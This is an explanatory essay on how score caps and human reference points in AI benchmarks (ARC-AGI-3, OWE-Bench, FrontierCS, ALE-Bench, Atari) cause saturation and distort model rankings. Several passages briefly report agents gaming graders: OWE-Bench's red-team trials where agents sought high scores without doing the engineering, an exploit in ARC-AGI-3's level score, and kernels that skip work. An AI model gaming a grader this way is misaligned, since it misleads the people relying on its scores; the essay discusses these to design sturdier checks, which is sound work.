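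In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Whether it needs slightly fewer actions than its predecessor or half as many, the two models' scores would look the same. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are too similar to tell them apart, and OpenAI's announcement of the earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, already used the word for that model's 99.9%.

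The scale still separates smaller systems. In the foundation's public competition, agents must run offline on limited hardware. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a single graphics processor and nine hours of running time.

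Some critics anticipated this limit. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 objected that the metric can't measure superhuman performance and is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human. The first point is right, but the second goes too far, because an agent that takes 25 actions where the human took 20 still gets 0.64, and the reference is usually the median finisher. Typical players don't get full marks either. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

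The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning, and a cap near the human level suits that aim. The cap also makes ARC-AGI-3 poorly suited to measuring what happens after the gap closes.

### Five kinds of ceiling in OWE-Bench

A designer who wants a scale to last can put the ceiling beyond anything achieved so far. *OWE-Bench*, from the company Mercor, takes this approach with 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or making a database faster. The starting artefact scores 0%, and results at or above the ceiling score 100%. Each ceiling is an estimate of what current technology can attain, but the evidence behind it varies:

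| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | What full marks require |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | For example, solving every chess puzzle |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | For example, coming close to the fastest time the hardware allows |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | For example, a concrete cost 0.37% below the best known design |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | Reaching a level that it suggests is attainable, as in most forecasting tasks |
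| Author's target | 2 | Reaching a value the task's authors chose |

Even a small margin can greatly affect scores when the starting design is close to the best known one. Suppose the best known building design costs $1,000,000 and full marks require $996,300. If the starting design costs $1,100,000, matching the best known design scores 96%. If the starting design costs $1,010,000, matching it scores only 73%, because the $3,700 margin is over a quarter of the distance between the anchors.

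Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average, 54.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. These scores "are not percentages of human capability", according to the benchmark's paper, and no point on the scale represents a human engineer. Some ceilings may be impossible to reach and others may be beatable, so 50% can mean halfway to a perfect answer on one task and halfway to an estimate on another. An experienced engineer given the same 4 to 18 hours per task might score well above or well below 54.6%.

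The choice of tasks also kept scores down. The designers gave leading agents three tries at each candidate task and dropped the task if an agent averaged at least two-thirds of full marks. Raising a task's ceiling therefore made the task more likely to be kept. The designers tested tasks with four models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. They did not use Fable 5.2, so no tasks were rejected because it scored well on them, which may explain some of its ten-point lead.

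Test conditions also affect scores. The published scores come from hidden cases, on which models scored 18 points lower on average than on the cases they could test against while working. On five tasks, doubling the time to the full limit raised the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points.

So far the cap has had little effect on the leading models' scores. On the aircraft task, only one of 112 attempts, a design by Fable 5.2, reached the cap. Across all tasks, that model averages only 68.3%, even counting just the best of its eight attempts on each.

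### Ceilings set by hardware

Some of OWE-Bench's engineering bounds apply to kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The method behind them is a roofline model. A processor can do only so many calculations per second and move only so many bytes per second to and from memory. A kernel can't finish before it has done all its calculations or before it has moved all its data, so

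minimum time = max(calculations / calculation speed, bytes / memory speed)

Suppose a hypothetical processor can do 1,000 trillion calculations and move 3 trillion bytes per second. A kernel that needs 2 trillion calculations must spend at least 2 milliseconds on them. If it also has to move 12 billion bytes, that takes at least 4 milliseconds. The two kinds of work can overlap, so the lower bound on its runtime is 4 milliseconds rather than 6. Memory is the bottleneck, so doubling the processor's calculation speed would not change the bound.

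Real kernels rarely keep the memory or the compute units fully busy throughout a run, so OWE-Bench gives full marks for closing 95% of the gap between the starting kernel and the bound. If the starting kernel takes 20 milliseconds, the bound is 4 milliseconds, and the gap is measured in runtime, a kernel gets full marks at 20 − 0.95 × 16, or 4.8 milliseconds. A kernel that takes 12 milliseconds scores (20 − 12)/(20 − 4.8), or 53%.

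This kind of ceiling doesn't require a human expert, and it doesn't change when someone publishes a faster kernel. It also avoids the problem with AutoLab's Fourier transform, where full marks were impossible to get. Graders can also use it to spot suspect results, since a measured time of 1 millisecond on the invented task would point to a broken timer or a kernel that skips some of the work.

Beating the bound could also point to a better algorithm. The hardware's speed is a firm limit, but the bound also assumes a fixed number of calculations and bytes, which is often only an estimate of the work a task requires. A program that needs fewer can legitimately beat the bound. For example, if half the numbers in a large table are zeros, a kernel that skips them may finish sooner than a bound calculated for the full table.

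### When the score guides search or training

A cap does more harm when a search uses the score to decide what to try next. In evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the software keeps the highest-scoring versions as starting points for further changes. In the Treasure Packing example, loads worth 1,000,000 and 1,020,000 both score 100, so the search can't rank the second above the first and may discard the better program.

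For this reason, Mang and colleagues let users request a score "without clipping to 100", an option intended for search frameworks such as OpenEvolve. On the unbounded scale, the two loads score 100 and 110, so the search can continue past the human reference. The cap rarely matters on the ordinary leaderboard. In January 2026, the best model averaged 33 on the 172 algorithmic problems with one attempt each, and the human reference averaged 87. But a search may make thousands of attempts at a single problem, and is far more likely to reach the cap.

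Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. A common method compares each attempt with the average of several attempts at the same task, then makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose four attempts would score 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 without a cap:

| Uncapped score | Difference from average | Capped score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.225 | 0.9 | −0.075 |
| 1.0 | −0.125 | 1.0 | +0.025 |
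| 1.2 | +0.075 | 1.0 | +0.025 |
| 1.4 | +0.275 | 1.0 | +0.025 |

With the cap, training encourages an attempt that only matches the reference as strongly as it encourages the best attempt. If all four attempts reach the cap, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the task. A floor at zero, which Chi and colleagues avoided, similarly removes differences between weak attempts.

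However, removing the cap increases the reward for errors and exploits. In a search that maximises an uncapped version of ARC-AGI-3's level score, the two-action exploit would score a hundred times as high as human-level play, and the search would build on it. An unbounded score therefore needs a stricter validity check. *OWE-Bench* tested its graders by telling agents to get high scores without doing the intended engineering, and in some of these trials the agents could read the grader's source code.

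A designer can also let the score level off gradually. In the FrontierCS security task, matching a 79-byte reference scores 80. A 40-byte input would score 88 and a 20-byte input 94, but no input could reach 100. The score still distinguishes better solutions during a search, and even the most extreme exploit gains less than 20 points over the reference.

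## When full marks lie below the best known result

On many scales, full marks start below the best known result, so a model can earn the top score with a solution that people already know how to beat. If the cap were exactly at the best known result, only a new record could go unrewarded. The cap may be lower because the formula allows some slack, because one reference has to serve many different inputs, because the benchmark author's own solution was weak, or because somebody has broken the record since the benchmark came out.

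### Slack in the square-packing formula

FrontierCS's square-packing task gives the best human packing 95 marks instead of 100, which Mang and colleagues say leaves space for better solutions. The grader compares the side of the submitted container with three values. The bound is √n for n squares, s is the side of the reference packing, and the naive side is √n rounded up to a whole number, which is what plain rows need. The printed rule is

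```
100                                                   if side = bound
95 + 5 × min(1, 1.1 × (s − side) / (s − bound))       if bound < side ≤ s
1 + 94 × min(1, 1.1 × (naive − side) / (naive − s))   if s < side < naive
0                                                     if side ≥ naive
```

Both fractions are ordinary normalised scores. The factor of 1.1 raises each by a tenth, so a packing reaches the top of its band after covering about 91% (1/1.1) of the distance.

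For ten squares, the naive packing has a side of 4 and the best human packing has a side of 3.7071, so the distance between them is 0.2929. A side of 3.8 earns 71.6 marks. A side of 3.7337 covers 91% of the distance and earns 95 marks, the same as the human packing.

A difference of 0.027 sounds negligible, but progress on these problems often comes in steps of about that size. Ellsworth, in *Squares in Squares*, lists older packings with their discoverers, and the formula shows what each would earn today:

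| Squares | Packing | Side | Mark without the factor | Mark with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Göbel, 1979 | 3.9142 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
| 11 | Hämäläinen, 1980 | 3.8856 | 88.5 | 95 |
| 11 | Trump, 1979 | 3.8771 | 95 | 95 |
| 17 | Göbel, 1979 | 4.7071 | 85.9 | 94.3 |
| 17 | Hämäläinen, 1980 | 4.6904 | 90.7 | 95 |
| 17 | Bidwell, 1998 | 4.6755 | 95 | 95 |

For 17 squares, the 1980 packing gets the same mark as the one that beat it 18 years later.

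Hämäläinen's packing of eleven squares uses only upright squares and squares tilted by 45 degrees. Stromquist (2003), in *Packing 10 or 11 Unit Squares in a Square*, proved that no packing of that type fits in a square with a side shorter than 3.8856. Trump's packing fits in a smaller square by tilting some squares at another angle, and eleven is the smallest number of squares for which the best known packing needs such an angle. A program that never tries other angles can still earn the full human mark.

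One advantage of slack is that it can stop a small improvement in the record from lowering the scores of earlier solutions. Between 2014 and 2024, the record for 55 squares fell three times, from 7.9548 to 7.9542, and all of these packings earn 95 when the newest is the reference. Without slack, a model that reproduced the 2014 packing would lose about a mark.

Slack is easier to justify when the raw metric is noisy. In *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), agents speed up real software, and a solution passes if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. If the expert cut a runtime from 100 seconds to 10, the agent needs a speedup of 9.5, which means finishing in about 10.5 seconds. Two timings of the same program can differ by a few percent, so a stricter rule would sometimes fail an exact copy of the expert's code. The side length of a packing doesn't have this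 noise, and rounding errors in the coordinates would justify a tolerance of perhaps a millionth, not 0.027.

A 95% rule also works only if the experts made the code much faster, because it applies to the whole speedup rather than to the gain over the original code. If the expert's speedup were only 1.05, the pass mark would be 0.9975, and the original program, with a speedup of 1, would meet it.

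### References no better than plain rows

Above 100 squares, the reference is four copies of a smaller packing. At 625 squares, plain rows beat the reference and still got full marks, but only because they reached the bound, which is rare.

For 101 squares, the formula divides 101 by 4, rounds up to 26, and doubles the side of the best packing of 26 squares. That side is 5.6213, so the reference is 11.24, even though 101 squares laid out in plain rows fit in a square of side 11.

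The rule then contradicts itself, because a side of 11 is both below the reference and equal to the naive side. Plain rows therefore earn 96.1 marks by the second line and 0 by the fourth. A grader that checks the conditions in the printed order would give plain rows a higher score than the best human packing of ten squares. One that checks the last condition first would give plain rows 0, but a packing with a side slightly under 11 would score about 96. The printed formula doesn't resolve this overlap, though the actual grading code may.

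The scale leaves little room for real progress. In September 2024, Károly Hajba packed 102 squares into a square of side 10.62. The reference for 102 squares is again 11.24, so Hajba's packing would earn 98.0 and plain rows, in the printed order, 96.2. A then-new human result would therefore score less than two marks above a trivial answer.

With the packings known in 2024, the reference never beats plain rows for more than 100 squares. Four copies come closest to beating plain rows when the number of squares in the smaller packing is just above a perfect square. The smaller packing's side would have to be below 5.5 for 26 squares, 6.5 for 37 or 7.5 for 50, but the best sides in Ellsworth's list are 5.62, 6.60 and 7.60. The task allows up to 10,000 squares, so plain rows match or beat the reference for 99% of the permitted sizes, though the test cases may not be spread evenly over them.

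The grader could catch the problem by computing both the recursive packing and plain rows, then using the smaller as the reference. It would still need a new rule for sizes where the two are equal, because the score divides by the distance between the reference and the baseline, which would then be zero.

### One ratio for every map

Another FrontierCS task, World Map, comes from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. The input lists the countries and the pairs that must share a border. The program has to assign each cell of a square grid to one country so that every listed pair shares a border and no other pair does. Smaller grids are better.

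The raw metric is the ratio R of the grid's width to the number of countries, and

score = 100 × clamp((6 − R) / (6 − 1.5), 0, 1)

A grid six times as wide as the number of countries scores zero. The reference ratio of 1.5 comes from a program, submitted at the olympiad, that achieves it on every possible input. Mang and colleagues know of no other solution that does, and they don't know whether a better one exists.

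Their own example has five countries and six required borders. The human expert's program drew it on a 7 × 7 grid and GPT-5's on a 15 × 15 grid. Two other widths show what happens around the reference:

| Grid | Ratio | Fraction before clamping | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 (GPT-5) | 3.0 | 0.67 | 67 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 98 |
| 7 × 7 (human expert) | 1.4 | 1.02 | 100 |
| 6 × 6, if one exists | 1.2 | 1.07 | 100 |

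The human result is already past the point of full marks, so nobody could earn more by beating it. The reference is a guarantee for every input, including the hardest, and many inputs allow much smaller grids. Suppose five countries lie in a chain, with country 1 touching only 2, country 2 touching only 1 and 3, and so on. Diagonal stripes solve this on a 3 × 3 grid:

```
1 2 3
2 3 4
3 4 5
```

The ratio is 0.6. A program that needs a 7 × 7 grid for the same chain uses more than five times as many cells but gets the same 100 marks.

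The remedy is to run the human program on each input and use its result as the reference, as Treasure Packing does. In the published example, the reference would become 1.4 and GPT-5's score would drop from 67 to 65. The change would mostly help at the top of the scale. It wouldn't help much on the chain if the human program also draws an unnecessarily large map there. That could happen, because a solution can be excellent in the worst case and still wasteful on easy inputs.

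### Weak reference solutions

Even a reference measured on the right input may be easy to beat. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks after changing the tests to print the quantity they measure. In one task, the agent speeds up a calculation on investment portfolios. The benchmark's own solution is about 1.3 times as fast as the original code, and two of the three leading models did about as well. The third, Claude Opus 5, had a median speedup of 10.9. That would score about 9 on the log-ratio scale without a cap, but a scale that ends at the reference would give all three models full marks.

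People who write a pass-or-fail test have little reason to produce a faster solution, since their solution only has to show that the task is possible. This becomes a problem when somebody later uses the same solution as the human reference on a graded scale.

A reference can also reflect competent but ordinary work. In a FrontierCS task on vector databases, the program searches a million stored items for the one most similar to each query. The raw metric is recall, the share of queries for which it returns the right item. The score runs from 0 at a minimum recall to 100 at the recall of a strong human-designed index, with a fixed limit on search time. Mang and colleagues obtained their human results by tuning the standard settings of well-known index types. If the reference recall were 95%, a new design with 99% recall would make a fifth as many mistakes and still score 100.

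Some scoring formulas have a second ceiling that is easier to miss. In FrontierCS's symbolic regression task, a program looks for a short formula that fits a set of data. The grader takes the ordinary clamped score for accuracy and multiplies it by 0.99 for every unit of complexity above that of the human reference formula. On one problem, the reference had a complexity of 12 and GPT-5's formula had 19, so GPT-5 loses about 7% of its marks. A formula with a complexity of 8 and the same accuracy as the reference would earn no extra marks, even though simplicity is half the aim of the task.

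Designers can check their own results for signs of a weak reference. Dong and colleagues suggest that if many runs reach the cap, the reference is probably too weak and should be replaced. They found this on four of the 13 tasks. Raising the cap instead would keep the weak reference, so a score of 1 would still mean very little.

### Records that have fallen

A reference can be the best known result when a benchmark comes out and be beaten later. The record in the Endless Exam's eight-colour counting problem, which mathematicians call a Schur partition, has been broken twice. Zhang measures the newer results against the original 5,041 to show the value of an uncapped ratio. The 2021 construction scores 1.049 and the current record 1.064. With a cap at 1, both would get the same mark as the original.

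An outdated reference can also mislead when scores are uncapped. A model that looked up the 2021 construction would score 5% above the human reference, even though it had only copied another human result. Anyone who wants to treat a score above 1 as a discovery therefore needs to check the literature again on the day of the test.

The packing of 29 squares shows how much a new record can move marks. John Bidwell reached a side of 5.9648 in 1998, and in 2004 Thierry Gensane and Philippe Ryckelynck used a computer program to reach 5.9343. The naive side is 6. The FrontierCS formula treats the two packings very differently depending on which one is the reference:

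| Reference | Mark for the 1998 packing | Mark for the 2004 packing |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 packing | 95 | 95.3 |
| 2004 packing | 56.4 | 95 |

The formula gives a model very few extra marks for beating the record but deducts many for falling just short of it. With the older reference, the improvement of 0.03 earns an extra 0.3 marks. Once the reference is up to date, a solution without that improvement loses nearly 39. This happens because 94 marks cover the short distance from plain rows to the record, while only 5 cover the much longer distance from the record to the bound.

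### World records in Atari games

Atari research went through a larger correction of this kind. By 2019, reinforcement-learning programs had far outscored the professional games tester whose scores were set as 100%, and researchers often called the programs superhuman. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Marin Toromanoff, Emilie Wirbel and Fabien Moutarde used human world records as the baseline instead and argued that the earlier claims might not be accurate.

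Two of DQN's best-known results show what the change does. The last two columns use the usual formula, with random play at zero:

| Game | Random play | Tester | DQN | World record | DQN against tester | DQN against record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 864 | 1,327% | 46% |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,298 | 42,684 | 89,218,328 | 2,539% | 0.03% |

In Video Pinball, as in Double Dunk, the tester barely beat random play. The new scale replaces that small gap with an enormous one.

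Part of the fall comes from different playing conditions. DQN's test games lasted at most five minutes, while a player trying for a record may play for hours, and longer games of Video Pinball allow higher scores. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore also proposed standard test conditions, including a time limit. A world record is a stronger reference than the tester's score, but the 0.03% overstates how much worse DQN was at pinball than the record holder.

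Later agents closed some of the distance. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester on all 57 games of the usual set, so comparing the best agents with the tester was now of little use. A year later, *GDI* reported a median score of 1,146% of the tester's level, yet its agent broke the world record in only 22 games. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) raised that to 24, which still left the world records standing in more than half the games.

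### What a new reference costs

The obvious remedy is to raise the reference. Under FrontierCS's policy, when models approach or pass a strong human result, maintainers can improve the reference solution or change the scoring thresholds. They can also tighten the time and memory limits or use harder test data without rewriting the problem, or add new problems. Mang and colleagues write that these changes preserve "comparability across versions", but that is only true if someone does extra work.

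In the invented Treasure Packing case, the greedy algorithm packs a load of 800,000, the reference program packs 1,000,000, and GPT-5's program packs 948,000, which scores 74. If a better human program packs 1,050,000 and becomes the new reference, GPT-5's program scores 148,000/250,000, or 59. Suppose a newer model then scores 65. A reader who remembers the 74 will think that models have got worse, although the newer model's load is 962,500, which is larger than GPT-5's.

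On a linear scale, old scores convert to the new one by a single multiplication:

new score = old score × (old reference − baseline) / (new reference − baseline)

Here the factor is 200,000/250,000, or 0.8, so a score of 74 becomes 59.2. On the log-ratio scale, the factor is log(old reference / baseline) / log(new reference / baseline). Each test case has its own factor, so converting a benchmark's overall average requires the score for each one.

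The conversion fails for solutions that had reached the old cap. A score of 100 could stand for a load of exactly 1,000,000, which would become 80, or for one of 1,050,000, which would stay at 100. The maintainers can easily recompute every score if they saved the raw values, but if they saved only the capped scores, they have to rerun the strongest programs, which matter most for the new reference.

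Other changes take more work. If the time limit is cut, the old raw values are no longer valid. In FrontierCS, models submit programs, so the maintainers can rerun the saved programs under the new limit without querying the models again. But if the task itself changed, an agent that had spent 12 hours on it would need another 12.

Old references can become inaccurate even when nobody edits them. Suppose an expert's program took 10 seconds on the original machine and an agent's took 20. On a new machine twice as fast, the agent's program takes 10 seconds and appears to match the expert's. Dong and colleagues avoid this by rerunning the baseline and the reference on the same machine as the submissions and using only the ratios between them. They also freeze and date both anchors so that two versions of a benchmark can share one scale.

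Benchmarks change quickly, so a model's FrontierCS score is ambiguous without a version. The FrontierCS paper of December 2025 describes 156 problems, while Inspect Evals' *Frontier-CS*, a packaged version that anyone can run, has 238. The Endless Exam fixes its references within each release, but they can go out of date before the next one.

Reference solutions are harder to keep up to date when they are secret. Under the Frontier-CS contributor guide, contributors send hidden test data and reference solutions by email. This presumably keeps models from learning the solutions, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when somebody has beaten one.

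### Linking versions with a few agents

When the tasks change, no formula can convert the old scores. Running every old model on the new version would solve the problem, but it would take many runs, since ALE-Bench alone has results for 145 models. School examiners face the same problem when this year's exam is harder than last year's, and they often solve it by comparing how the same people do on both.

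A benchmark can estimate an old model's score on a new version by running a few other agents on both versions. Suppose three agents score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the old version and 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 on the new one. Each new score is three-quarters of the old one, so an old model that scored 0.5 would probably get about 0.375. Real agents' scores won't fit a single ratio this closely, and an old model may be unusually good at the kind of task added in the new version.

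Dong and colleagues tried this by treating one half of ALE-Bench as an old version and a harder half as its successor. Re-running three reference agents linked the two halves almost as well as re-running every old model, with accuracy only 1 to 3 points lower, and avoided most of the runs. But both halves came from the same series of contests, and a link to a version with quite different tasks would probably be less accurate.

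The linking agents also have to remain available. Companies withdraw old models, so it would be sensible to include at least one whose weights anyone can download. An agent that scores close to zero or full marks on either version is no use for linking them, because you can learn little from that score about how much harder the tasks have become.

### Targets nobody can reach

A designer who worries about weak references may set the target too high. In the square-packing formula, the five marks above 95 are for packings better than the human reference. For ten squares, that reference is a packing Frits Göbel found in 1979, which fits in a square of side 3.7071. Nobody can earn the extra marks there, because Stromquist proved in 2003 that no smaller square is possible.

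For eleven squares, most of the marks for beating the best known packing were unattainable long before anyone proved that packing optimal. Stromquist proved that no packing could have a side below 3.789. FrontierCS measures progress towards √11, or about 3.317, so even a packing at Stromquist's bound would have earned only 95.9, which is 0.9 more than the best known packing. Since 2026, that 0.9 can no longer be earned either. According to Trump's page *Packing 11 unit squares in a square* (2023, since updated), Ahmed and others used AI assistance to prove his 1979 packing optimal.

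*Packing Unit Squares in Squares* (Friedman, 1998) gives a proof that the smallest square that can hold eight unit squares has side 3, which is also the side needed to pack them in plain rows. The best possible packing is therefore also the naive baseline, so the printed rule gives it both 95 and 0.

The strongest proven bound for each number of squares would be a better upper anchor. The scale would then show how much room for improvement might remain, and where the record equals the bound, matching them could earn 100. However, a new proof would change the marks of existing packings, as it does in ORAgentBench.

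On a graded scale, an unreachable target does less harm than a weak reference. A score capped at a weak reference gives every solution that beats it the same mark, and no calculation can recover the differences between them. If the target is unreachable and every model can get at most 95, the order of the models stays the same, and a reader who knows the limit can allow for it. The scores are also closer together, but multiplying them by a constant spreads them out again.

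Pass-or-fail scoring also loses information when the target is far above what most models can achieve. Dong and colleagues re-scored ALE-Bench so that a model passed a contest only if it matched the human winner. Of the 46 models released by the end of 2025, 89% scored zero on all 40 problems, as did 73% of the 95 later models. These models' solutions varied widely in quality, but they all received the same score.

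## What capping at the human level does to model rankings

Capping scores at a human reference makes little difference to a ranking while most runs fall short of the reference. Once the leading models regularly pass it, they all get full marks and the benchmark can no longer rank them. Designers usually respond with a harder version, which makes it hard to compare new models with old ones. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, and found that only a third of a card's results for agents were comparable with those of the same company's previous flagship.

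Saturated benchmarks also give companies weaker evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, most of the company's autonomy evaluations had saturated. To judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research jobs, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

Dong and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule causes some of this saturation by scoring the same existing runs from five benchmarks in three ways. The pass-or-fail score is 1 for a run that reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The capped score gives partial credit between a baseline and the human reference, but no extra credit beyond the reference. The log-ratio score keeps increasing past the reference, up to a maximum of 3.

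Suppose the original program takes 100 seconds and the human expert's version takes 10. With the log-ratio for partial credit, four agents would score as follows:

| Agent's runtime | Pass or fail | Capped | Room above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 1 second | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The human reference is the median contestant on ALE-Bench, the expert's speedup on SWE-fficiency and a gold medal on MLE-bench. On AlgoTune it is the supplied solver, which is ordinary library code, and on a set of METR's tasks it is the result of a person hired to attempt them. The passing bar sometimes differs from the reference. An AlgoTune program passes if it is 1.1 times as fast as the solver, while passes on MLE-bench and METR's tasks are decided by their official verdicts.

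### Sorting models into tiers

To compare the three scores, Dong and colleagues counted the tiers each score produced among the top ten models. A tier is a group of models whose scores are statistically indistinguishable. The top model leads the first tier. Going down the ranking, each model joins the current tier unless it did significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts and leads a new tier.

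A permutation test checks whether the gaps between models are significant. It randomly swaps the models' scores within each task many times to see how large a gap can arise by chance. The test considers all pairs of models together, which limits the chance of even one false difference between models to 5%.

Models in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, a point Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make about a similar analysis in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. Suppose a benchmark can detect differences of 4 points, and three models score 80, 77 and 74. The first two models share a tier and the third starts a new one, although the benchmark can't separate the third from the second.

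Since a count of tiers is crude, Dong and colleagues also report a saturation index, S. They adapted it from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*:

S = exp(−R²), where R = n^(1/4) × (average gap between first and fifth) / (standard deviation of the gap across tasks)

Here n is the number of tasks. If the first model beats the fifth by 0.2 on average over 40 tasks, and the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, R is about 1 and S is 0.36. Doubling the average gap lowers S to 0.02. An S near 1 means the top five are within the noise, and an S near 0 means they are clearly separated.

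The table gives the number of tiers and the index S for each score:

| Benchmark | Runs above the reference | Tiers: pass or fail | Tiers: capped | Tiers: room above | S: pass or fail | S: capped | S: room above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (145 models, 40 tasks) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| SWE-fficiency (7 models, 430 tasks) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
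| AlgoTune (18 models, 154 tasks) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| METR's tasks (20 models, 210 tasks) | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available | 0.51 | 0.55 | not available |
| MLE-bench (27 models, 74 tasks) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

### ALE-Bench with and without the cap

The cap affects ALE-Bench most clearly. Five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, so a pass-or-fail score puts the whole top ten in one tier. Partial credit below the median human doesn't help separate them, because the best models rarely score below it. Dong and colleagues also tried pass-or-fail scoring up to the median human and graded credit only above it. This produced all three tiers, so the differences that separate the leaders are in their scores above the median human.

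With only 40 problems, the third tier is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues repeatedly resampled the problems, the pass-or-fail score always gave one tier, while the log-ratio gave at least two in 99.6% of the samples.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) officially converts each result into a "performance" value based on where it would have placed among the human contestants, rather than scoring it as pass or fail. These values resemble chess players' Elo ratings and usually lie between 0 and 3,500. Imajuku and colleagues wanted the benchmark to stay useful after models passed the best humans. Their official score also gives three tiers, so the log-ratio is no improvement on it. The experiment shows what ALE-Bench would have lost by using pass-or-fail scoring, as most agent benchmarks do.

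Stanford AIMS Lab's public *ALE-Bench* page records only whether the contest judge accepted each program, a much lower bar than beating the median human. There, o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores 0.98, ahead of GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting (0.975) and Claude Fable 5 (0.96). Yet when Imajuku and colleagues gave o4-mini-high one attempt at each problem, its average performance was 841, compared with 1,260 for the human contestants.

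More runs beat the reference on AlgoTune than on any of the other benchmarks, but removing the cap helped less there. The number of tiers rose from two to three, and the index fell only from 0.63 under pass-or-fail scoring to 0.58.

### Benchmarks that gain nothing from extra room

On SWE-fficiency, partial credit below the expert's speedup did the most to separate the models. The score capped at the expert's speedup sorted the seven models into five tiers, and giving credit above that level reduced the number to four. About a third of runs beat the expert, so credit above the reference does not necessarily help separate models even when many runs exceed it. It probably matters more whether the leading models pass the reference on nearly every task, and on SWE-fficiency they still differ in how often they do.

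SWE-fficiency's official score has no cap, yet it separated the models worst of all, with one tier and an index of 0.95. In *SWE-fficiency*, Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) chose a ratio to the expert's speedup because it "explicitly rewards surpassing experts" and leaves models much room to improve. But they combine the task scores with a harmonic mean, which failed tasks dominate. The difference may also come partly from the choice of tasks, since the official score covers all 498 and the re-scoring only 430.

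MLE-bench's pass-or-fail score already ranked models well, with four tiers and an index of 0.10. Graded credit made the ranking less clear, and allowing scores above the gold-medal level made it even less clear. Kaggle metrics include some extreme values, which increase the variation between tasks faster than the average gap between models.

Few runs on METR's tasks beat the human reference, so capping scores at that level loses little information. The released data also don't include scores above the reference, so Dong and colleagues could not compute the third score.

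### Asking models to beat the contest winner

A designer could also keep pass-or-fail scoring and set a higher bar. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench by comparing the same programs with different bars. They split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. The table shows the number of tiers in each group's top ten, and how well each score's ranking agrees with the models' contest ratings:

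| Score | Tiers, earlier | Tiers, later | Agreement, earlier | Agreement, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the median human | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Beat the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| One bar tuned on earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| A separate bar for each problem | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Six bars for each problem | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Capped | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
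| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Log-ratio, no cap | 1 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Log-ratio, capped at 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Percentile | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The agreement figures are values of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.90 means that the two rankings order 95% of model pairs the same way.

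Requiring models to beat the contest winner separates the later top ten into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models then score zero on every problem and tie for last place. A bar chosen to separate the earlier models succeeds but ties the later ones. Setting each problem's bar where half of the earlier models pass doesn't help either. Any single bar distinguishes models for which success is uncertain, and raising it only changes which models those are.

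Six bars per problem separate models much better than one. A model earns more credit for each bar it passes, so both weak and strong models can score differently from those ranked near them. Medical statisticians have long known about this effect. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that turning a continuous measurement into categories loses information, and that the loss is greatest with two categories.

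The comparison with a real successor benchmark is incomplete because a new version usually adds tasks as well as raising the standard, and Dong and colleagues did not simulate adding tasks. They also had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models. Among the 32 with verifiable dates, the log-ratio still gave three tiers and the median-human bar still gave one, but the separation was weaker, with the index rising to 0.41.

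### Which graded score ranks best

The capped score becomes less useful for ranking models as they improve. It splits the earlier top ten into two tiers but puts the later top ten in one. That may be acceptable if the aim is to measure how broadly a model performs at the human level. Atari researchers adopted a mean score clipped between 0 and 1 for this purpose, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), because clipping prevents a very high score in one game from making up for failure in another. But Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games, so its capped mean would be 100%, and no later agent could improve on it.

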